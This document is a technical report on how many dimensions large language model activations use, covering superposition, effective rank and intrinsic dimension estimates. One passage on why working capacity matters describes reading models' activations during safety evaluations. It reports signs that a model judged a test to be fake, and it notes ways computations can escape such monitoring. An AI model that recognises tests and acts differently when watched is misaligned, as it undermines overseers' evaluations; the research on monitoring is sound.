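# Low-dimensional representations and limited working capacity in large language models

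## What a model's activations are, and three senses in which they can be small

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It represents each piece of the text as a list of numbers, thousands of them in current models, and revises that list many times before making a prediction. Researchers study these lists partly to find out how much of the available space a model uses. Some measure how widely the numbers vary over large samples of text. Others try to count how many separate things a model can keep track of at once, much as psychologists count the items a person can hold in mind. Published estimates range from one or two to thousands, largely because the studies measure different things.

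### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table of learned vectors called the embedding. The number of coordinates in that vector is the model's ambient dimension, d. The original transformer had d = 512, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this field, has d = 4,096. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each with two main components.

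Attention moves information between positions. The network computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At that point "it" could refer to the chicken or the road, and attention gives both words a high weight, so the vector at "it" includes information from each. A layer has many attention heads, which perform this computation in parallel.

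The other component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feedforward layer, which works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer (2,048 units in the original model), applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to d coordinates.

Both components add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the arithmetic for layer l as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

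h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, h′ₗ is the vector after attention has added its output, and hₗ is the vector passed to the next layer. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. From here on, an activation means its value at one layer for one position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those scores. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The new token is added to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

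Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the picture of a stream that every layer reads from and adds to in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, because whatever a layer adds stays available until some layer removes it. They noted that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading information and writing back its negative. Demand for space in the stream is evidently high, but we can't infer from that alone how many separate items the stream carries.

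### The text and the vector

A transformer keeps information in two places, which discussions of its "memory" often confuse. The first is the context, which consists of the text so far and the vectors the model has already computed at each earlier position. Attention can read from all of it, so a name on the first page of a long document is still available many pages later. The second is the activation at the current position, a single vector of d numbers regardless of the text's length. An MLP block takes only this vector as input, so attention must bring two numbers into the same vector before the block can add them.

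*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, draws the same contrast. It estimates that the store at each position holds on the order of tens of concepts, while access to earlier positions through attention has no comparable limit.

A model may be unable to use text that is in its context. *Lost in Transmission*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, attributes failures of reasoning over long inputs to limits on how much information can flow accurately through attention heads. Some problems, such as working out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, require these heads to pass along a lot of information accurately. A failed memory test therefore does not show which store was at fault. The item may still be in the context, but attention may have fetched the wrong thing, or fetched the right thing along with several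 others that blurred it.

### Features and superposition

The individual coordinates of an activation have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. In this report, a feature is a property of the text or of the model's state that a direction represents, for example that the passage is in French. The projection of an activation onto the direction gives the feature's strength. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. They treat the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions, as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

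Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe one of the better-studied exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two fairly small open models, arrange the days of the week in a circle. They then intervened on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did sums with weekdays and months, and found that the models were using the circles to compute. Because a circle lies in a plane, "Tuesday" counts as one item but takes up two directions.

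Language models seem to represent far more properties, or features, than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, and this works because few features are active at any one time.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is called interference. This is tolerable when only one or two features are active. But when all five are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so the reading along every direction is 0.

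Random directions overlap much less in spaces with more dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.03. A nonlinear decoder can also suppress interference that is rare and small, though it shrinks the true values somewhat, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory. Small networks that researchers train to study this do learn to represent more features than they have dimensions.

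The superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and that sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary) have recovered millions of features, many of them interpretable. Barez and colleagues consider both observations inconclusive. Their review notes that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons, as happens whenever orthogonal features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Dictionary methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

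### Three counts that come apart

Suppose the hypothesis holds in a very simple form, where the activation space has 1,000 dimensions and the model has 10,000 feature directions spread evenly through it. Every activation is a sum of exactly 5 of these directions, each with its own strength. There are three reasonable ways to measure how large this system is.

One can count how many linear directions the activations from a large body of text spread over. They spread over all 1,000, because different passages use different features and the features' 10,000 scattered directions together span the space. Effective rank is one such count.

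One can instead count the independent ways a single activation can change slightly while the same features stay active. Here there are five, because only the strengths of the five active features can change. This count is the intrinsic dimension, which researchers usually estimate from the distances between neighbouring points. There are more than 800 million billion ways to choose 5 features out of 10,000, so the full set of possible activations consists of an enormous number of five-dimensional pieces spread across the whole space.

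One can also count the features present in the activation, which again gives 5. Of the three measures, this count is the closest to working capacity, the number of separate items a model can hold and use at once. The two can differ because a feature can be present without any later layer using it. To find out whether the model uses all five, researchers have to alter the activation or test the model's behaviour.

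Local variation and the number of active items agree in this example only because each feature has one strength that is free to vary. Small changes to the assumptions pull the counts apart:

| Version of the example | Linear directions over the whole set | Ways one activation varies locally | Features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |
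| One common factor scales all five strengths together | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Each feature varies freely within a plane | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| All 10,000 directions lie in one 50-dimensional subspace | 50 | 5 | 5 |

A model whose activations spread over nearly every available direction may therefore still handle only a few things at a time. A low intrinsic dimension also does not show that few items are active, because many active items may vary together. This is plausible in real text, where topics, grammar and tone constrain one another.

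### Human working memory as a yardstick

Several studies of language models borrow their tests, and sometimes their benchmark figure, from research on human working memory, the ability to keep information active and manipulate it. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can remember about seven chunks in short-term tasks. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that Miller's seven was a rough estimate and that the underlying limit averages about four. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) gives the current figure for simple visual items as about three or four.

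A chunk is whatever a person treats as a single unit. The letters I, B, M, C, I, A are six chunks to someone who does not know the abbreviations IBM and CIA, and two to someone who does. Cowan's lower number appears only when people cannot combine items into larger chunks or refresh them by rehearsal. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) notes that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limited resource.

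The same difficulty applies to models. Five active features might represent five unrelated facts or five aspects of one idea, and a capacity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which. The comparison with people is also loose because people, unlike models, have no verbatim record of the last hundred pages to consult. However, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe human memory in a way that is close to the transformer's two stores. In their account, the limited part holds pointers, which have no content themselves but index details held in a temporarily activated part of long-term memory. The limit of three or four would then apply to the number of pointers, each of which leads to much more information.

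### Why the size of the working space matters

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers. If each position can also keep only a few separate items in usable form, that limits what a model can work out before it writes anything down. For harder problems, the model would have to use a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer. Writing a result down puts it in the context, where attention can retrieve it later, so the activation vector no longer has to hold it. However, each forward pass adds only one token to the text, which limits how much information it can record this way.

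Such a ceiling would appeal to people who supervise AI systems, because a model that cannot carry out a long plan silently has to write some of it out. A vector that holds only a few usable items at a time might also be easier to read directly, especially if those items correspond to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports trying this on Claude models during safety evaluations and finding unspoken assessments, including signs that the model took a test scenario to be fake. It does not present these readings as sufficient for monitoring, because well-practised computations can bypass the representations its method detects, and a plan whose central concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly.

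## How many directions the activations use: evidence from variance

Most measurements of how much of the activation space a model uses start from variance. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, saves each token's activation at one layer, and measures how far these vectors spread in each direction. If the vectors all lay in a flat sheet, they would have no variance perpendicular to it. Real activations vary a little in every direction, so the researcher must decide how much to count directions with very little variance. Much of the disagreement over whether activations are low-dimensional comes from that decision.

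### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance. It has four steps:

1. Arrange n activations as the rows of a matrix with d columns.
2. Subtract the average activation from every row, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero.
3. Find the direction along which the rows vary most. This is the first principal component.
4. Among the directions at right angles to the first, find the one along which the rows vary most, and continue in this way until there are d components.

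Software finds all the components at once, as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. A singular value decomposition of the centred matrix gives the same directions and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, where λᵢ = σᵢ²/n. Each singular value is therefore proportional to the standard deviation along its direction. Either list is called a spectrum.

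A model in superposition has more features than the d available principal components, so one component may mix many features.

### From a spectrum to a single number

Several formulas reduce a spectrum to one count of directions. Take a cloud of points in three dimensions with variances 8, 1 and 1.

The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the top direction, Σλ/λ₁. Here it is 10/8, or 1.25. It depends only on the top direction's share of the total variance.

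The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Here it is 100/66, or about 1.5.

The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, is e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. Each share is pₖ = σₖ/Σσ, and H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. In the example, the singular values are proportional to 2.83, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, and the effective rank is about 2.6. Some papers apply the same formula to the variances instead, which gives shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of about 1.9.

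All of these formulas give 3 when the three variances are equal, and 1 when only one direction has any variance. Between those extremes, they can differ widely in a large space. Suppose one direction out of 4,096 has a variance of 1,000 and every other direction has a variance of 1. The stable rank is about 5, the participation ratio is about 26, and the effective rank is about 1,300 from variances and about 4,000 from singular values. All four values are correct, but they differ because the stable rank reflects the one strong direction, while the effective rank from singular values gives great weight to the thousands of weak ones.

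Many papers instead count the components needed to reach 90% or 95% of the total variance. In the three-dimensional example, 90% takes 2 components and 95% takes 3.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is also highly biased when there are few data points, and propose a corrected version. For example, if the data spread equally in all 4,096 directions, a sample of 1,000 points gives a participation ratio of only about 800.

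### The mean and a few very large values

Two further choices can change the answer more than the formula does. One is whether to subtract the mean. The other is how to treat a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. Their effect on the three-dimensional example is as follows:

| Version of the example | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|---|
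| Variances 8, 1 and 1, centred | 1.25 | 1.52 | 2.63 |
| Not centred, with the mean 10 units from zero along a weak direction | 1.09 | 1.18 | 2.11 |
| Centred, with the largest variance raised from 8 to 800 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.34 |

Both problems have a long history in work on language models. Researchers found that activations are anisotropic, meaning that the vectors for unrelated words point in broadly similar directions instead of spreading evenly. This looked like evidence that models use only a narrow cone of the available space. They also found that a few "rogue dimensions" matter a great deal. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) connects these older findings (Ethayarajh, 2019; Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) with what people now call massive activations, which are single coordinates a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones, usually at the first token of a text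 or at punctuation.

One such vector can make a whole passage look one-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on its effect. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. Then, without centring,

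σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The top direction therefore has at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the 1,000 ordinary vectors after it, then M is 10,000 and R is 1,000, measured in units of one ordinary vector's squared length. The top direction then has at least 90.9% of the total, even if all the other vectors are at right angles to the first.

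Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. Normally the entropy of the spectrum falls to 0.02 in later layers, but after this change it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5. The change also stopped attention heads from concentrating on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly traces the effect to one layer, where the first token's vector suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every input, so we can't learn much from it about how the model represents the text.

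Centring does not solve this. A huge vector that occurs once per passage shifts the average only slightly, so it is almost as far from zero after the subtraction as before. Scaling every activation to the same length works much better, as Wang found for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with d = 1,024. The stable ranks in this table follow from the share of variance that the study gives for the largest direction:

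| Centred activations from Qwen3-0.6B | Stable rank | Effective rank (variances) | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 of 28, as they are | 1.0 | 1.06 | 121 |
| Layer 14, scaled to equal length | 17 | 309 | 782 |
| Last layer, as they are | 7.5 | 193 | 823 |

The last row describes a single set of activations. It uses 0.7%, 19% or 80% of the available dimensions, depending on the formula.

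Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information in early layers, compress it in middle layers and refine it in late ones. In the table, however, the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B has a higher variance-based effective rank than the last layer once all vectors are scaled to equal length. At least in this model, the apparent compression comes mostly from a few very long vectors, and the ordinary tokens remain well spread out.

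### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

The most thorough measurement of this kind comes from a separate group, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activations of each type, subtracted the mean, dropped vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from average, and computed the effective rank from the singular values. Ten million activations appear ample for a space of 4,096 dimensions, because five repetitions on different text gave attention outputs at one layer an effective rank of about 2,523 each time, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

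In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The residual stream's effective rank hardly changed with depth. It was 3,664 in layer 7, 3,611 in layer 15 and 3,634 in layer 23.

High variance does not guarantee that a direction matters to the model, so Wang and colleagues added a test of function. They replaced the activations with versions that kept only the top k components, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The score compares three values of the prediction loss:

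fraction recovered = (loss with activations set to zero − loss with k components) / (loss with activations set to zero − original loss)

Recovering 99% of the loss required 39.1% of the dimensions in attention outputs, but 95.3% in MLP outputs and 96.9% in the residual stream, or nearly 4,000 directions in the residual stream. A lower target would require fewer dimensions.

Attention writes mostly into part of the residual stream, while the MLP writes into nearly all of it. The architecture partly explains the attention result. Each head produces a short vector, and the model joins these end to end into a vector z of length d, then multiplies z by a learned output projection matrix. Together, the heads have just enough dimensions to fill the whole space, provided that no two of them write in overlapping directions. The variance along any output direction is the product of how much z varies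 along the matching input direction and how strongly the matrix amplifies that direction. Wang and colleagues measured these two factors separately and found that variation in z accounts for the strongest output directions, while the matrix mainly causes the steep decline among the weakest.

This makes it harder to train the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features. Training starts from random directions, many of which never become useful when the autoencoder is trained on attention outputs. In a dictionary of a million features, 87% were dead, meaning they never activated on 10 million tokens. Starting the directions inside the active subspace and changing the optimiser reduced this to below 1%.

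The 90% figure for the residual stream is common, though not universal. These are the effective ranks for middle layers of several other models, with the percentage of the full dimension in brackets:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
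| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention outputs. The narrow range of text may explain this for code, but not for Qwen3-4B on general text. One possible explanation is that large coordinates remain in the data, since dropping unusually long vectors would not remove a coordinate that is large at most positions.

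Even so, the residual stream of most models in this study is not low-dimensional by this measure, and reducing it to a few hundred directions would seriously impair the model. A single activation may still represent only a few things, as in the earlier example of 10,000 scattered features.

Some of the spread may also come from the identity of the current token, since its embedding stays in the residual stream. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) trained models in which every attention and MLP block had to write into one small subspace, shared by all layers and adjusted slowly during training. They did this to reduce the data passed between computers during training, which fell by up to 99%. The models learned almost as fast as ordinary ones, but performance suffered when the group restricted the token embeddings in the same way. A transformer can therefore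 manage with low-dimensional updates to a high-dimensional token embedding. The updates in ordinary models are evidently not this low-dimensional, given the 90% effective rank of MLP outputs in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why other studies find few dimensions

Several papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that often fewer than 10% of the components accounted for 90% of the variance.

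They measured only a narrow range of the models' activations. They gave the models scientific abstracts, took one vector per abstract from the position just before the model would begin its reply, and analysed each of six subjects separately. Activations from the ends of physics abstracts, for example, have a lot in common. Wang used every token position in a set of instructions and answers, scaled the vectors to equal length, and needed about 690 of 1,024 components to reach 95% of the variance in a normally fine-tuned model. The models and thresholds also differ, but the choice of text and positions probably explains much of such a large gap.

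A threshold on variance also leaves out directions that the model may need. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the leading components might show that a passage is about physics, while weaker ones distinguish fluid dynamics from condensed matter. An experiment in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It tested six models on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, normally answered 97.0% correctly. With only the 50 highest-variance directions of its activations left, it scored 30.8%, and with only the top 10 it scored 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It still scored 97.0% with only the top 50 removed, so the model hardly needed those directions for this task.

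The most extreme figures are for attention's query, key and value vectors. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, found that in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the stable rank of queries and keys was only about 0.1% of the maximum, and that of values about 0.5%. But stable rank measures only how far one direction dominates. The last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, for example, has a stable rank of under 1% of its dimensions but an effective rank of 80%. The paper's formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a large shared mean could produce such low figures by itself.

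The same paper has better evidence that keys and values are compressible. It describes models trained with keys and values confined to small subspaces that shift from one stretch of text to the next. This constraint cut communication between computers by more than 95%, and training converged as well as it did without the constraint. Keys and values may therefore need few dimensions within any one stretch of text. The residual stream can still use most of its dimensions, because a key only has to contain what other positions need to find it.

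### Low rank across prompts and continuations

Researchers can also look for low-dimensional structure in a model's outputs, without examining its internals. The unembedding matrix computes the scores for all tokens, or logits, from a vector of d numbers, so a table of next-token logits for any number of prompts has a rank of at most d. This architectural limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, restricts which sets of predictions a model can express.

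Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds for longer continuations. They built a matrix with a row for each prompt h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a possible next token z. Each entry is the logit the model gives z after reading h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The softmax bottleneck does not force this matrix to have low rank, because each new continuation adds another block of columns.

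They used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and kept the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation. In all five trained models, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, σᵢ ≈ C·i^(−a). The exponent a was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and between 0.56 and 0.58 for the four smaller models. It was 0.374 for an untrained copy of OLMo-1B.

The squared error left after keeping r components is the sum of the remaining σᵢ². As the matrix grows without limit, this sum stays finite only if a is greater than 0.5. For any chosen relative accuracy, a fixed number of components is then enough, however many prompts and continuations are added. If a is below 0.5, the number of components needed grows with the matrix.

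The trained models' exponents are only slightly above 0.5, so "low rank" is a weaker claim than it sounds. With r components, the relative error shrinks as r^(0.5 − a), where a is the exponent. At OLMo-7B's exponent, halving the error in a matrix of unlimited size would take about 200 million times as many components. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, so it may not stay above 0.5.

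They then used the structure to generate text, expressing a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts. They ran OLMo-1B only on those other prompts and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence totaled 2.85 over 15 tokens, compared with 17.77 for the same model when it could see only the last five tokens. Even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense, the total was 4.95, and the continuations clearly used information from the target prompt.

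This is a striking regularity in how prompts relate to one another, but the procedure drew on 40,000 prompts, so it does not show that a few numbers are enough to describe each one. For the model as a whole, the low rank suggests that a fixed-length vector can approximately summarise a prompt's influence on everything that might follow. Golowich and colleagues prove that, for texts of fixed length, a model has a logit matrix of rank at most r exactly when a simpler system can reproduce the model. That system keeps r numbers and updates them by a linear rule that depends on the latest token and its position. Such an approximation would be notable in a transformer, because a transformer can use all of the earlier text. But it would not show how many items a real model holds in one activation, since the model may spread the summary over many positions and layers.

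### Effective rank during training

The number of directions the activations use changes as a model learns. Li and colleagues followed OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through pretraining, and measured the effective rank of the last token's activation from its variances. They call this statistic RankMe, but Wang uses that name only for a version based on singular values, so the figures in the two papers are not comparable.

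Effective rank first fell sharply, while the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models became better at reproducing short word sequences from their training data. After that it declined again, and the models made most of their improvement on a test of factual questions during this phase. It sometimes rose and fell again later in training. In a simplified mathematical model, Li and colleagues obtained the second decline only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the vocabulary had more tokens than the activation had dimensions. Both conditions hold for real language models.

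After pretraining, the change in effective rank depended on the training method. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. This last stage made the model better at solving mathematics problems within 16 attempts but worse within 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. These results are correlations, so the change in rank may not have caused the change in behaviour.

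*GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that their singular values barely changed, even when the models' behavior did. Post-training mostly changed which directions the matrices act on. The spread of activations can therefore change without a comparable change in the rank of the weights.

A model's effective rank can rise as the model gets worse. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples until its loss on new text was 75% higher than that of a normally trained copy. The effective rank computed from variances rose from 175 to 329, and the version computed from singular values also rose. An excessive learning rate also damaged the model, but it lowered the effective rank computed from singular values. A monitor that flagged any rise or fall in effective rank detected every damaged run, but it gave earlier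 warning than the loss in only one of nine cases, by 10 training steps.

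## How many ways activations vary locally: evidence from nearest neighbours

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the number of ways activations vary locally, whereas effective rank describes the spread of the whole collection. A crumpled sheet of paper extends in three dimensions, but an ant on its surface can walk in only two, so the sheet's ID is 2. Most published estimates for language models are between 5 and 40, even though the activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

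### Why distances to neighbours reveal dimension

If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance at which we look for a point's neighbours doubles the number we find. On a flat surface we find four times as many, and in a solid block eight times as many. In general, the number of points within a radius r grows as r^D, where D is the dimension. Curved surfaces follow the same rule over short distances, because they look flat from close up.

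When the dimension D is large, a point's nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. In two dimensions, the radius around the point has to grow by 41% to include twice as many neighbours. In 20 dimensions, it has to grow by only 3.5%, because 1.035^20 is about 2. Estimators therefore calculate D from how slowly the distances increase from one neighbour to the next.

### Three estimators

Let rⱼ be the distance from an activation to its jth nearest neighbour, and suppose that the points have the same density everywhere out to the kth neighbour. Each of the k − 1 closer neighbours is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius rₖ. The probability that it lies within a smaller distance r is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, (r/rₖ)^D. It follows that the values of ln(rₖ/rⱼ) behave like k − 1 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1/D. Their log-likelihood is

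ln L(D) = (k − 1) ln D − D Σ ln(rₖ/rⱼ)

where the sum runs over the k − 1 closer neighbours. Setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004:

D̂ = (k − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ/rⱼ)

This gives one value per activation. To get a single value for N activations, one can add up all their log ratios and divide N(k − 1) by the total.

The simplest case is k = 2, which leaves one log ratio per activation:

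D̂ = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

This is the TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues proposed in 2017 in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so curvature and uneven density affect it less.

Suppose that ln(r₂/r₁) averages 0.05 over 2,000 activations, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from an activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is then typically about 5% farther away than the first, and the estimated dimension is 1/0.05, or 20. If the ratios are independent, the standard error is about 20/√2,000, or 0.45. If the activations evenly filled all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the average would be about 0.00024.

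GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, repeats the estimate over larger neighbourhoods. It uses the ratio μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ. Of the 2k − 1 points that are closer than neighbour 2k, neighbour k is the middle one, so the ball that reaches it has about half the volume of the larger ball. For large k, μ is therefore close to 2^(1/D). Its exact probability density is

f(μ) = D(μ^D − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^(D(2k−1)+1)]

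where the beta function B(k, k) makes the total probability equal 1. With k = 1 this becomes Dμ^(−D−1), the distribution behind TwoNN. For larger k there is generally no formula for the most likely D, so software searches for it numerically. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that the distributions for different dimensions also overlap less as k grows, which makes them easier to tell apart.

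The estimate can depend on k. The closest neighbours may differ mainly by noise, which hides the true dimension, while more distant ones may lie around a bend or in a region of different density. *intRinsic* (2021), a guide to a software package, explains that larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but require uniform density over a wider area. Researchers therefore try k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes.

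### What the points are

An ID describes a cloud of points, so its meaning depends on which activations the cloud contains. If the cloud contains the last-token activation from each of many prompts, the ID measures how many ways the model's state varies from one prompt to another. If it contains the activations for all the tokens in one prompt, the ID measures how many ways the state varies across positions in the text. If it contains one activation for each step of a generated answer, the ID measures how many ways the state varies as the model writes.

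### About 20 dimensions at the peak

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The data were passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the activation at every token position, or about 1,800 activations per layer. This cloud mixes tokens from the same passage with tokens from different ones. In every model, the ID rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the end:

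| Model | Coordinates | Peak ID (TwoNN) | Peak ID (maximum likelihood) | Final-layer ID (maximum likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension peaks at between 1% and 3% of the ambient dimension. The peak hardly changes with model size, so the percentage is lower in the larger models mainly because they have more coordinates. Maximum-likelihood estimates from the same activations peak 20% to 39% higher than the TwoNN estimates, which is a bigger gap than the one between the TwoNN peaks of any two of the models.

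Estimates for other models and texts are similar. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 open models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. They used the activations at the last token of many multiple-choice questions, and most of their estimates were between 5 and 37.

These figures are consistent with an effective rank of 90%, and an ID of 20 need not mean 20 active features, as in the earlier example of 10,000 scattered features. The estimates could also be too low, because nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high and points are sparse.

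### The rise and fall across layers

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the middle-layer peak. They used five models of about seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. From each of three collections of text they drew 50,000 extracts of 20 tokens, divided them into five sets of 10,000, and saved the last token's activation at every layer. They estimated the ID with GRIDE, usually with k between 16 and 128, and doubling or halving k changed the results very little.

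In four of the models, the ID was high from about layer 6 or 7 until about layer 20. In OPT-6.7B the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layer, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo-7B.

The peak seems to depend on what a model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into extracts, the ID stayed low in every layer, although each token occurred just as often as before. An untrained model had no peak even on normal text. As Pythia-6.9B was trained, the ID increased and its peak became more pronounced.

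They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's activations to test what information was available there. Around the start of the peak, the probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and at detecting which of 1,000 words it contained. They became better at detecting sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one. Accuracy at detecting these changes generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak and stayed high afterwards. In OPT-6.7B, where the peak is late, accuracy levelled off late too. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern.

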